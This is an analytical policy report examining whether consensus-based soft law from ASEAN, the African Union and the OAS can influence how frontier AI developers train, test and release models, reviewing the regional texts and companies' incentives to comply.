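# Whether Consensus-Based Soft Law Among Middle Powers Can Shape Frontier AI Development

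## What is being asked, and the terms it depends on

The question is whether soft law from three regional organisations can change how companies train, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Soft law is a written rule or standard that its makers expect states or companies to follow but that no court or regulator can enforce as law. Three regional organisations have issued soft law on AI: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with 11 member states; the African Union, with 55; and the Organization of American States (OAS), which spans the Americas and the Caribbean. The companies that train the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such models at about 90 percent.

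The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the idea that outside states can exert substantial influence on American and Chinese development "untenable in the world as it is today". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, see room for a narrower role. In their view, no such state acting alone can write a treaty that constrains the leading laboratories, but these states can build the working machinery around treaties, and the published record does not yet settle the sceptics' case. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as influence, and careful definitions can narrow the second disagreement.

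### Soft law, binding law and consensus

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in 2024, is soft law in the sense that a company faces no fine or lawsuit for ignoring it.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is harder to classify. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The accord counts as soft law because it is voluntary, but the US government also controls exports, and a company may keep its promises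 with that in mind. If the six companies comply, that will be weak evidence that companies would follow guidance from a body without that power.

Binding law is a treaty, statute or regulation that creates legal duties, whether or not anyone enforces it. An example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the online law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days of discovering it.

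SB 53 contains a borderline case between soft law and binding law. It requires a company to write and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company approaches incorporating international standards and industry best practice. A non-binding standard written elsewhere can therefore gain legal force under California law if the company incorporates it into its framework.

Softness is also different from vagueness, though people often confuse the two. The deadlines in the White House accord are more exact than many statutory duties, while a binding duty to act responsibly may barely constrain a company. Most of the rules at issue here are soft, however precise they are. Schwab and colleagues collected provisions relevant to powerful AI models in twenty jurisdictions and found only 22 percent of them in binding law. Lawyers call the process of soft law becoming binding "hardening".

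Under consensus, members adopt a text only if none of them objects. This is the basic rule in ASEAN's charter. Any one of the eleven members can hold up a document, so any that passes tends to contain what the most reluctant member could accept. The African Union is a borderline case. Its founding act says the assembly of heads of state decides by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can pass most decisions when consensus fails, so a lone objector has less bargaining power.

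### Middle powers, frontier developers and general-purpose models

In diplomacy, a middle power is a state that is neither a superpower nor a small power. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* traces how the label, once typical of Canada, Australia and South Korea, has spread to Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. For AI, the term needs a narrower definition: a state or bloc, such as Kenya, that hosts no frontier developer but has some weight as a market, rule-maker or diplomatic actor. Schwab and colleagues adopt much the same definition, partly because an older one, which covered only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, would have left out Kenya and Nigeria. Both countries are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample.

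France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count the two countries as middle powers because, according to published estimates, neither company had trained a model with enough computing power to reach the frontier by 30 July 2026. A single large enough training run by either company would change its country's classification.

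The OAS raises a different difficulty. Most of its members are middle powers, but the United States, home to the developers that OAS guidance might address, is also a member. The US government can press for weaker wording or refuse to join a text. If it accepts a text, though, that text would reach American companies with their own government's consent, which no ASEAN or African Union text can have.

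Evidence about middle powers in general therefore applies only partly to the three organisations. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, eight belong to one of them: Singapore in ASEAN; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in the African Union; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the OAS. Singapore is the only one of Southeast Asia's eleven states in the study, so coverage of that region is thin.

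A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clear examples. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A count of operations is easier to apply than a judgement of capability, but it is only a proxy for capability.

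The words "at or near" can include a company that trails the leaders, such as China's Moonshot AI. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it without permission. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test in which models tried to break into a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. On that measure Moonshot is behind the frontier, but close enough that excluding it would be odd.

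A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and serve as the base for many products. The term comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The models underneath ChatGPT and Claude clearly qualify. A general model that a hospital supplier has tuned heavily for reading scans is a less certain case, because it keeps some of its breadth but nobody uses it. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and a model can be general without being near the frontier.

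Models also differ from products. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI can add a filter or a warning to it, or withdraw it from a country, without changing the underlying model.

### Who regulates the developers at home

In the United States, binding rules written specifically for frontier models come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These laws are fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while the ones that passed match what the industry was already doing. California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 and later removed it, but Illinois kept it in its law.

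The federal government has mostly opposed state regulation of this kind. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government's own oversight has relied on voluntary agreements. Five developers let a federal centre test their models before release, though no statute requires them to.

The US government can also issue binding orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

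China's Interim Measures for generative AI instead apply when a provider offers a service to the Chinese public, and they exempt research and internal tools, according to Compliance Week. A service able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it launches. Scholars disagree about how strict this is. In ChinaTalk's *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many firms now merely register, while the policy researcher Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which amounts to a licence. In either case, regulators are mainly concerned with what a model tells the public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes regulators who focus on information security and content, and laboratories that treat safety as a matter of compliance.

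### What counts as shaping development

Shaping development means causing a developer to train, test or release a model differently than it otherwise would. A rule might change a company in four ways, only two of which meet this definition.

The first is training, which includes the data the company uses, what it rewards the model for, and which abilities it tries to remove. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, and the result carries over to every product built on the model.

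Testing and release come next. A company may run an extra test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, let outsiders examine the model, delay a launch, or give access to a small group before the public. The American licensing order of June 2026 applied at this stage, stopping the release of the two models but leaving their training untouched. "Release" here means whether, when and in what form a model leaves the company at all, so a decision to stay out of one country, with everything else unchanged, counts as a local matter.

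Local product behaviour is a separate level from development because changes to it do not alter the model that the rest of the world uses. Examples include a filter for one country's election law, a notice in a national language, or a missing feature. Such changes can still matter a great deal to the people who live there, and Leicht argues that middle powers should put their effort into how AI arrives in their own societies.

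Last, a rule may change what a company writes about itself in its policy papers, published principles and compliance statements. Such documents can be easy to vary. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that a provider can give European customers full documentation and other customers very little, while supplying both with the same trained model.

The boundaries are unclear in two places. A duty to publish test results may also be a duty to test, because a company with no results may have to run the test to comply. A rule about market entry may also be a rule about development. Leicht makes this point against those who say that national laws regulate only sales, arguing that if a company cannot enter a vital market without changing how it builds the model, the entry condition is in effect a rule about building. The classification depends on what the company changed in response to the rule,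 whatever the rule's heading.

### The counterfactual test

A change at the right level is not enough to meet the definition. The definition includes the words "otherwise would have", so the test compares what the developer did with what it would have done if the rule had never existed and all else had been the same. Three invented cases show how the test works.

Suppose a regional guide recommends adversarial testing before release, in which staff try to make the model misbehave. A developer that has done this for two years reads the guide, finds nothing to change and announces that it complies. The developer does fully comply, but the guide has had no influence on it. If the developer had instead been about to drop the tests to save money, and kept them because of the guide, the guide would have shaped development, even though a comparison of before and after would show no change.

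Suppose one country bans any model that can imitate a real person's voice from a short recording. The developer decides that maintaining two versions is too much trouble, so it removes the ability in training and releases the altered model worldwide. The ban has shaped development, but it is binding law. A regional guide, which is soft law, has shaped development here only if the country would not have passed the ban without it.

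In the third case, a developer cites the guide approvingly in a policy paper but shows no sign of changing its training, tests or releases. This case fails at the first step because only the company's writing has changed. The citation still shows that somebody in the company read the guide, so an investigator might ask whether the people who run the tests did too.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, except in invented cases. The usual substitutes are the order of events, the company's earlier practice, and the behaviour of rivals the rule did not reach. Binding law has the same problem. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators recorded that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all reported consistently. The existence of these frameworks therefore cannot measure the law's effect on those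 companies, which is whatever the law added to their earlier practice or kept them from dropping.

### The argument for influence, premise by premise

There are two ways in which regional guidance could pass this test. In the direct route, a developer follows the soft law itself. The argument needs three premises:

1. The text contains a specific request to developers, one that a company could recognisably follow or fail to follow.
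2. Developers have a reason to follow it without a penalty.
3. They would not have done the same thing anyway.

A developer might follow a guide today because it expects the guide to become law in a few years. This counts as the direct route, because the developer has no legal duty to comply yet. But its motive depends on how strongly it believes the guide will become law, so doubts about the indirect route also weaken this form of the direct route.

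In the indirect route, soft law leads states to pass binding rules, and those rules move the developer. It needs four premises:

1. The guidance leads member states to pass similar binding duties.
2. Developers then change the model everywhere, and not only in the members' markets.
3. Losing those markets would cost a developer more than complying.
4. Neither the developer's home government nor the members' own dependence on its models cancels the threat.

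The word "leads" in the first premise depends on its own counterfactual. If a parliament would have copied the EU's AI Act anyway, a regional guide had no effect on its law. The second premise depends on divisibility, the degree to which a company can comply in one market while leaving its product unchanged elsewhere. The same premise underlies one version of the Brussels effect (the spread of EU rules beyond the EU), in which companies apply those rules worldwide. The remaining two premises concern deployment leverage, the bargaining power that comes from being able to refuse or limit a model's use in a market.

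The last three premises amount to a comparison of costs. G is the cost to the developer of changing the model everywhere, L is the cost of making a separate version for the members' markets, M is the profit it would lose if those markets closed, and p is the developer's estimate of the probability that the members would close them. A developer that looks only at cost will change the model everywhere when G is smaller than both L and p × M. If a local version is cheaper than a global change, the developer will not change the model everywhere, however large the members' markets are. The same is true if p is too small, and p will be small if the members cannot do without the model or fear retaliation from Washington or Beijing. A home government can also raise G by punishing a developer that gives way to foreign rules.

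Each route fails if any of its premises is false, so a route can be unlikely to work even when each premise is likely to be true. If each of the four premises in the indirect route had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent. The routes are alternatives, so one can work even if the other fails. A premise can also be useful without holding in every case. It may hold for a duty to run one more test but not for a duty to retrain, or for a company that sells heavily in Jakarta and São Paulo but not for one that releases its weights publicly.

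## What the ASEAN, African Union and OAS instruments ask of developers

The direct route requires a text with a request that a developer could clearly follow or fail to follow. ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS produced five main texts on AI between 2023 and January 2025, and ASEAN's leaders added a sixth in October 2025. Most of the requests in these texts are addressed to governments and to organisations that use AI. A handful of sentences, nearly all in one ASEAN document, concern the companies that train models.

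### Who adopted each text, and for whom

ASEAN's digital ministers agreed on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore in February 2024. According to DW's *AI regulations*, all ten of the then member states joined the agreement. The guide is voluntary and is for "organisations in the region" that design, develop or deploy "traditional AI", roughly systems that classify, predict or recommend. ASEAN left generative AI, which produces text and images, mostly to a later document. The guide distinguishes the developer, which designs or produces a system, from the deployer, which puts it to use. When a firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

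The guide's seven principles give most tasks to deployers, who should disclose when they use AI, test regularly for bias, assess risks before launch and plan for security incidents. Developers share a few tasks, such as avoiding manipulative design and building in privacy from the start. ASEAN expects deployers that buy a system to work with the seller on transparency, so this part of the guide applies to the seller only through the deployer.

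The guide also describes one procedure that resembles a check before release. In Singapore, government teams that build products on large language models (the models behind chatbots) need approval from a central group before they test a product on users outside the team, and again before full launch. ASEAN presents this as an example of good internal governance but doesn't recommend the two approvals to every developer, so the example is not a specific request about release.

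ASEAN's expanded guide on generative AI followed in January 2025. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), credits the digital ministers with approving it, along with a Responsible AI Roadmap for member states. ASEAN wrote this guide for policymakers, unlike the first, and its recommendations appear under the repeated heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". A closing clause recommends that member states apply them "on a voluntary basis". A developer reading the guide therefore finds mostly optional advice to governments about work ASEAN might take up.

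The African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Like the assembly of heads of state, the council can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. Under the strategy's opening call to action, member states should write national AI strategies and develop rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems". The private sector should invest in AI and help Africa build its datasets, computing power and skills, but the call to action includes no requests about how companies train or test models.

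The African Union (AU) strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In its first phase, which runs through the end of 2026, the AU planned to set up governance frameworks, support national strategies and raise money. A review is due in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

The OAS texts address developers even less directly. Member states launched the Inter-American Framework on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence, known by its Spanish initials MIGDIA, in 2023. According to the OECD's policy database entry, *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026), the framework consists of thematic guidelines, a regional study and a model policy. All three are meant to help governments build national frameworks.

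In December 2024, science and technology ministers met in Washington and adopted the OAS declaration *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024). Its twenty operative paragraphs address member states and OAS bodies, and companies appear as partners in dialogue, training and research. The first paragraph urges states to "engage in an effort to ensure" safe development, wording so weak that a state would find it hard to violate. The declaration does not state a voting rule or record any dissent. The OAS's *VII Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology* (2024) describes the meeting as focused on building consensus around policies.

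### The sentences about training and testing

The requests closest to frontier development are in the expanded ASEAN guide, in a chapter of principles that precedes the recommendations. ASEAN asks organisations to be open about the types of data they train on and how they processed that data, "within reasonable commercial bounds". It encourages developers and deployers to set numerical standards for acceptable results. It also asks developers to protect any copyrighted training material they retain and to have a plan for data breaches. Other passages cover bias in training data and fine-tuning, limiting the collection of personal data to what is necessary, and safeguards that make a model refuse to reveal personal data.

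Several of these would count as shaping development if a company acted on them because of the guide. For example, a developer that rebalanced its training data to represent Southeast Asian languages better would have changed the model. But the ASEAN guide describes safety as reducing risk to an acceptable level and lets deployers or developers settle the details of what is acceptable, so companies will rarely judge that they have fallen short.

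The guide mostly describes existing testing practices. ASEAN explains that many companies use red teaming, or adversarial testing, and that many train models on human or automated feedback to make unsafe answers less likely, but it does not ask companies to do either. A footnote names two public test sets as common tools, BOLD (23,679 prompts for measuring bias) and RealToxicityPrompts (more than 100,000 prompts). ASEAN sets no target score for either, though an outsider could run both on any model open to queries.

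Elsewhere in the guide, ASEAN identifies a problem with developers' conduct and then assigns itself the task of addressing it. It writes of a "critical need for upstream developers to share important information" with the organisations that deploy their models, then says that ASEAN can look at guidelines on common elements of disclosure. It proposes regional benchmarks and a list of preferred tools for independent testing, and shared definitions for incident reporting. If ASEAN completed this work, it could produce precise requests to developers, but the guide does not contain them.

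### One page on frontier risk

ASEAN's drafters did consider frontier models. The summary of the expanded guide mentions frontier and systemic risks from highly advanced models, "but which are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". It is unclear whether "which" refers to the risks or the models. If it refers to the models, the statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide. The guide explains at length that leading Western models perform poorly in Thai and Vietnamese, so people in the region were evidently using them.

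A later page, under the heading "future consideration", covers help with biological and other weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of human control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN advises policymakers to be aware of these risks and calls for more study. The page contains no requests to developers, such as to test for dangerous abilities, hold back a model or inform a government before release. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not pose a risk of loss of control, but it treated large-scale cyber-attacks as possible. By July 2026, the strongest closed models in the British and American test described earlier were completing the simulated break-in more often than not.

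The African Union's strategy comes closer to a check on development than anything in the ASEAN guides or the OAS declaration. It calls for an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant potential effects on African societies. But the proposal sets no threshold for "large-scale" and does not specify what follows if the board refuses, or whether a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would have to apply. Developers would not have to do anything under the proposal until the AU creates the board.

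### What an outsider could check

An outsider can check whether a request has been met only if they know who has to act and what result to look for. The table applies that standard to the passages most relevant to people who train models, with one OAS paragraph for comparison.

| Text | Request | Who has to act | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN, 2025 | Describe types of training data and how the company processed them | Developers and other organisations | Whether a description is public, though "commercial bounds" can excuse gaps |
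| ASEAN, 2025 | Create quantitative benchmarks for acceptable outcomes | Developers and deployers | Whether the company publishes any; ASEAN names no required test or score |
| ASEAN, 2025 | Consider guardrails against prompts outside the intended use | Developers and deployers | How the product responds to such prompts; a filter would be enough |
| ASEAN, 2025 | Protect retained copyrighted works and plan for data breaches | Developers | Very little, because the evidence is internal |
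| ASEAN, 2025 | Look at guidelines on what developers disclose to deployers | ASEAN | Whether ASEAN has issued guidelines |
| African Union, 2024 | Set up a board to review large-scale systems | African Union | Whether the board exists and who applies to it |
| OAS, 2024 | Develop model governance frameworks | Member states | Whether states have produced one |

Only the first two rows come close to meeting the first premise of the direct route. Both contain requests that an outsider could partly verify and that a developer could meet by publishing documents. The premise therefore holds weakly for ASEAN. It does not hold for the OAS declaration, and for the African Union it depends on a board that the strategy only proposes. None of the requests in the table would require a company to run a particular safety test or delay a release.

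### Texts since 2025

ASEAN's most relevant later step is its AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. The member states adopted a declaration on establishing it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting safeguards for the deployment of AI. The declaration left the network's operating rules and funding to ministers. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Six months later, Kao (2026) said in a Shanghai speech, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, that the network "will be formally established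 within this year".

A working network could eventually fill some of the gaps in the guides, since a permanent staff can write and update tests in a way that a meeting of ministers cannot. It would also deal with companies directly. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) notes that the plan includes collaboration with industry and with ASEAN's Dialogue Partners, the outside powers it has formal relations with. But the network's published functions cover research, cooperation and deployment, and do not include the power to examine a model.

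In the same Shanghai speech, Kao described a shared consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans", a far stronger statement than anything in the adopted texts. Taken literally, it would rule out the stated aim of several frontier developers. However, Kao did not address the remark to any company or propose a way to hold anyone to it.

ASEAN's recent agenda leans towards business adoption of AI. Its leaders planned a declaration on AI for small firms for their November 2026 summit, and Singapore plans to use its turn as chair to promote wider use of AI and easier cross-border data flows, as Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. ASEAN's digital economy agreement also covers cooperation on AI, but it is binding and belongs to the indirect route.

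Some member governments want more than the regional texts contain. Singapore's foreign minister asked the United Nations in September 2026 for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia called in November for ASEAN and China to cooperate on regulatory safeguards. Both governments took their proposals to a forum larger than ASEAN, perhaps because of where the developers are or because it is difficult to persuade every neighbour.

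In the Americas, ministers have also continued to meet on AI ethics separately from the OAS. Seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries signed a declaration in Cartagena in August 2024, and a meeting in Santo Domingo in June 2026 approved a roadmap for 2026 and 2027. The OECD lists the roadmap's themes as governance and regulation, talent and work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. These are again mainly tasks for governments.

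### What consensus does to a text

Giving every member a veto can block demands that would pass under a two-thirds rule. Suppose each of ASEAN's eleven members has a 90 percent chance of accepting some demand on developers, independently of the others (both assumptions are invented). The chance that all eleven accept it is 0.9 to the eleventh power, or about 31 percent. The chance that at least eight accept it, enough for a two-thirds majority, is about 98 percent. Real governments share interests and follow one another, so unanimity is more likely than in this calculation. They can also rewrite a demand until the last objector accepts it, which usually means weakening a verb or adding an exception.

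The expanded ASEAN guide has many such phrases, including "where possible", "can consider" and "within reasonable commercial bounds". The first guide left out contested subjects. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a draft in October 2023 that, unlike the EU's law, listed no unacceptable uses of AI. The draft also asked companies to consider cultural differences. Reuters pointed to the members' widely divergent rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech, including Thailand's laws against criticising the monarchy. Members would have had to agree on some of those subjects to write a common list of forbidden uses.

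It is harder to show that consensus caused the weak wording. Drafters writing for small firms or hoping to attract investment would have hedged in the same places. Comparing the three bodies gives some support to the veto explanation, because the African Union, which can fall back on a majority vote, produced the most demanding proposal, the ethics board. But the board appears in a long list of aspirations, and member states could agree to it without yet having to pay for it. Three organisations with different purposes are too few to separate the effect of a voting rule from the effects of other differences between them.

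Defenders of these organisations can reasonably claim that consensus also has an advantage, because a government that could have blocked a text but did not will find it awkward to call it a foreign imposition. ASEAN records that all its member states developed the expanded guide together, so a regulator in any of them can cite it without first defending where it came from. This helps most with demanding provisions, since vague ones are easy to keep endorsing anyway, but demanding provisions are also the most likely to be dropped in negotiation.

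A consensus text also does not prevent a government from changing its policy. The OAS declaration's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" also appears in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, about five weeks after the Washington meeting. The United States could change course without disowning the declaration because the declaration required so little of it.

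### Who influenced whom

Much of the evidence about how regional guidance is drafted shows companies influencing the texts, rather than the reverse. In October 2023, three sources told Reuters that ASEAN's draft guide was circulating among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for feedback. An IBM executive welcomed its close alignment with a voluntary American framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Meta and Google did not comment. Any changes the companies requested, and ASEAN's response, are not public.

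That gap matters because the draft was already light when Reuters saw it. Officials in three ASEAN countries explained the light approach by saying the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits. One described the guide as "guardrails" that would still permit innovation. The EU had meanwhile sent officials around Asia to argue for stricter rules, with little success. The record is at least as consistent with governments wanting light rules and industry not objecting as it is with governments giving way to lobbying.

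ASEAN also consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's earlier ethics guidelines when drafting its 2024 guide, and cited Singapore's national framework as an example. LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) interprets ASEAN's approach as a refusal to take sides among the great powers, and expects it to give technology companies more freedom to experiment. The expanded guide's reading list includes the EU's AI Act, Chinese government documents, and papers from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

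Accenture, a consulting firm that installs AI systems for clients, had a closer role in the expanded guide. ASEAN discloses that it consulted the firm's experts. Accenture also supplied one of the guide's four case studies and the estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region through 2038. The firm has an interest in wider use of AI, though it does not train frontier models.

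The ASEAN guide cites two papers by Anthropic researchers to explain how training can make models safer. Anthropic had already published these methods as its own when ASEAN described them, so its use of them is not evidence of ASEAN's influence.

The clearest outside influence in the OAS comes from the United States government. On 12 December 2024, during the ministers' meeting, the United States and the OAS secretariat launched a project called "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas". The United States contributed more than $1.1 million, according to the U.S. Mission to the OAS (2024). The country where most of the leading developers are based was thus paying for work on rules its neighbours might adopt. Executives from major technology companies had also joined OAS policy dialogues on AI in 2023.

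The grant shows that Washington had access and the power to set the agenda, but not that it weakened the declaration. The Biden administration was promoting AI safety abroad at the time and may have wanted firmer language than other members did. The shared phrase is also weak evidence, because a United Nations resolution that the United States sponsored had used the same words in March 2024, and the OAS could have taken them from there.

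The African Union's strategy gives reason not to blame companies for these texts' general silence about training. Its acknowledgements list AU bodies, regional economic communities, the African Development Bank, UN agencies and individual experts, and thank UNESCO for technical support, but they include no AI company. Yet the strategy asks hardly more of frontier developers than the ASEAN guides do, which suggests that the purpose of these texts explains the silence better than who was consulted.

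### The case that the texts had a different purpose

Defenders can answer that these documents were not meant to steer frontier laboratories, so leaving out training is no failure. The African Union's strategy supports this view. It reports that Africa had 1.8 percent of the world's large data centres in 2023, and that existing centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand. Under the principle "Local First", the strategy gives priority to African solutions for problems such as food security and health care. A government with unreliable electricity and few trained specialists has more urgent concerns than how an American company tests its models for safety.

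The developers in ASEAN's examples are similarly local. PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model in the expanded guide, has 3.7 billion parameters and was never meant to compete commercially with the largest systems. The Thai government is spending about $3 million on a national model, ThaiLLM. The teams behind these models are developers as ASEAN uses the term, but they are far from the frontier. Advice on documentation, data quality and open testing tools may be quite useful to them, and some of it could change how they train their models.

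The defence works well for the 2024 ASEAN guide, which covers only traditional AI and organisations in the region. It works less well for the expanded guide, which describes the dangers of highly advanced models and a critical need for developers to disclose more, but makes no direct request about either. ASEAN's officials also claim a larger role than is consistent with the defence. Kao told the Shanghai meeting that ASEAN was contributing to "shaping the global AI governance", and cited the guides as part of that contribution.

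Guidance for users could still reach a frontier developer through its customers. A hospital or bank that follows the 2024 guide has to explain the AI systems it buys, which requires information from the supplier. If enough buyers asked the same questions, a developer might find it easier to publish the answers than to reply to each one, and might have to run new tests to obtain them. The common disclosure elements that ASEAN proposed in 2025 would give buyers across the region one set of questions, but the expanded guide still lists them as an area to explore.

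## Why a company would follow a rule that does not bind it

The expanded ASEAN guide contains a few requests that a developer could act on, but no penalty for ignoring them. It can therefore influence a developer directly only if the developer has a motive to comply and does something it would not have done anyway. Theories of soft law suggest several motives. Frontier developers have also accepted nonbinding commitments at summits in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris, so there is some record of what they do with such commitments.

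### What theories of soft law explain

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, gives the standard account of soft law. A rule becomes softer as it weakens on any of three dimensions, which are obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the extent to which the rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it calls for. Delegation is how far the parties give someone else, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply it.

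The expanded ASEAN guide is weak on all of them, since it also assigns no one to decide whether a company has complied. The White House accord, with its fixed dates and outside auditors, is much more precise than the ASEAN guide and delegates somewhat more.

Abbott and Snidal also explain why governments choose soft law. It is quicker to negotiate, requires them to give up less sovereignty, lets them learn while they still understand a problem poorly, and makes compromise easier between strong and weak states. These reasons fit ASEAN's choice of a guide. But the theory mainly concerns commitments between states, and companies do not sign ASEAN guides, so it does not explain why a company would comply.

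Later work on AI deals more directly with companies. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that international cooperation on AI still depends on state authority. Companies and charities attend the meetings, but states set the agenda and control how soft law is negotiated and implemented. On this view, a voluntary commitment gets much of its force from the host government's ability to legislate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on rewards, pointing out that governing often works through incentives, which include legal protection and easier market access as well as fines.

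### Reputation

A company that ignores a public expectation loses reputation only if somebody notices and can show that its conduct fell short of the text. The news then has to reach people whose opinion matters to the company, such as large customers, investors, researchers it hopes to hire or officials deciding on a contract. The company ends up worse off only if those people react strongly enough that the loss exceeds what it saved by ignoring the text.

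A company is easier to criticise for breaking its own promise than for ignoring somebody else's advice, because the critic doesn't first have to persuade the audience that the advice was good. The regional guides are advice, so critics face the harder task. The guides are also mostly too vague for anyone to show a breach, and none of the three organisations publishes a comparison of developers. ASEAN's planned AI Safety Network could partly fill this gap with little effort by publishing a yearly list of which developers describe their training data, a disclosure already requested in the expanded guide.

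### A shared standard

Sometimes a company follows a standard because that is easier than choosing its own. A developer with customers in dozens of countries receives many versions of the same questions about data, testing and security. If one format for the answers becomes common, nobody has to enforce it, because each company gains by using the same format as the others, much as drivers gain by keeping to the same side of the road.

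Ball also notes that frontier developers could save effort by sharing safety research and information. Sharing directly might breach competition law, so they need an intermediary, either a government or a private body. A regional organisation could in principle fill this role.

For a company to follow a voluntary standard, the standard must be precise enough to apply and be the one other companies are using. ASEAN's guides mostly do not meet both requirements. They draw on American, European and Singaporean documents, so a developer already using those documents gains little by switching to the regional version.

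Tests in Southeast Asian languages are a possible exception. ASEAN has proposed regional benchmarks, and a good test of whether a model's safeguards work in Thai or Vietnamese would have fewer established competitors than another general framework. If ASEAN builds one, a developer might adopt it because building its own would cost more. ASEAN would then be influencing developers directly.

### Fear of stricter law

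A company may also follow a guide in the hope that legislators will see no need for a binding law. Suppose following the guide costs c, and the law would cost the company a further h. The probability of the law is q if the company ignores the guide and r if it complies. Complying pays when c is less than (q − r) × h. If compliance costs $2 million and the law would cost a further $50 million (both figures invented), complying pays only if the company expects it to lower the chance of the law by more than four percentage points.

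The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities, so a strong threat of legislation is not enough to make a company comply. If parliament will pass the law whatever companies do, a company cannot avoid it by complying, although it may still adapt early to spread the cost. Companies are also tempted to free-ride, since each benefits when its rivals' good behaviour makes legislation less likely. With so few frontier developers, officials can see who is holding out, which weakens that temptation.

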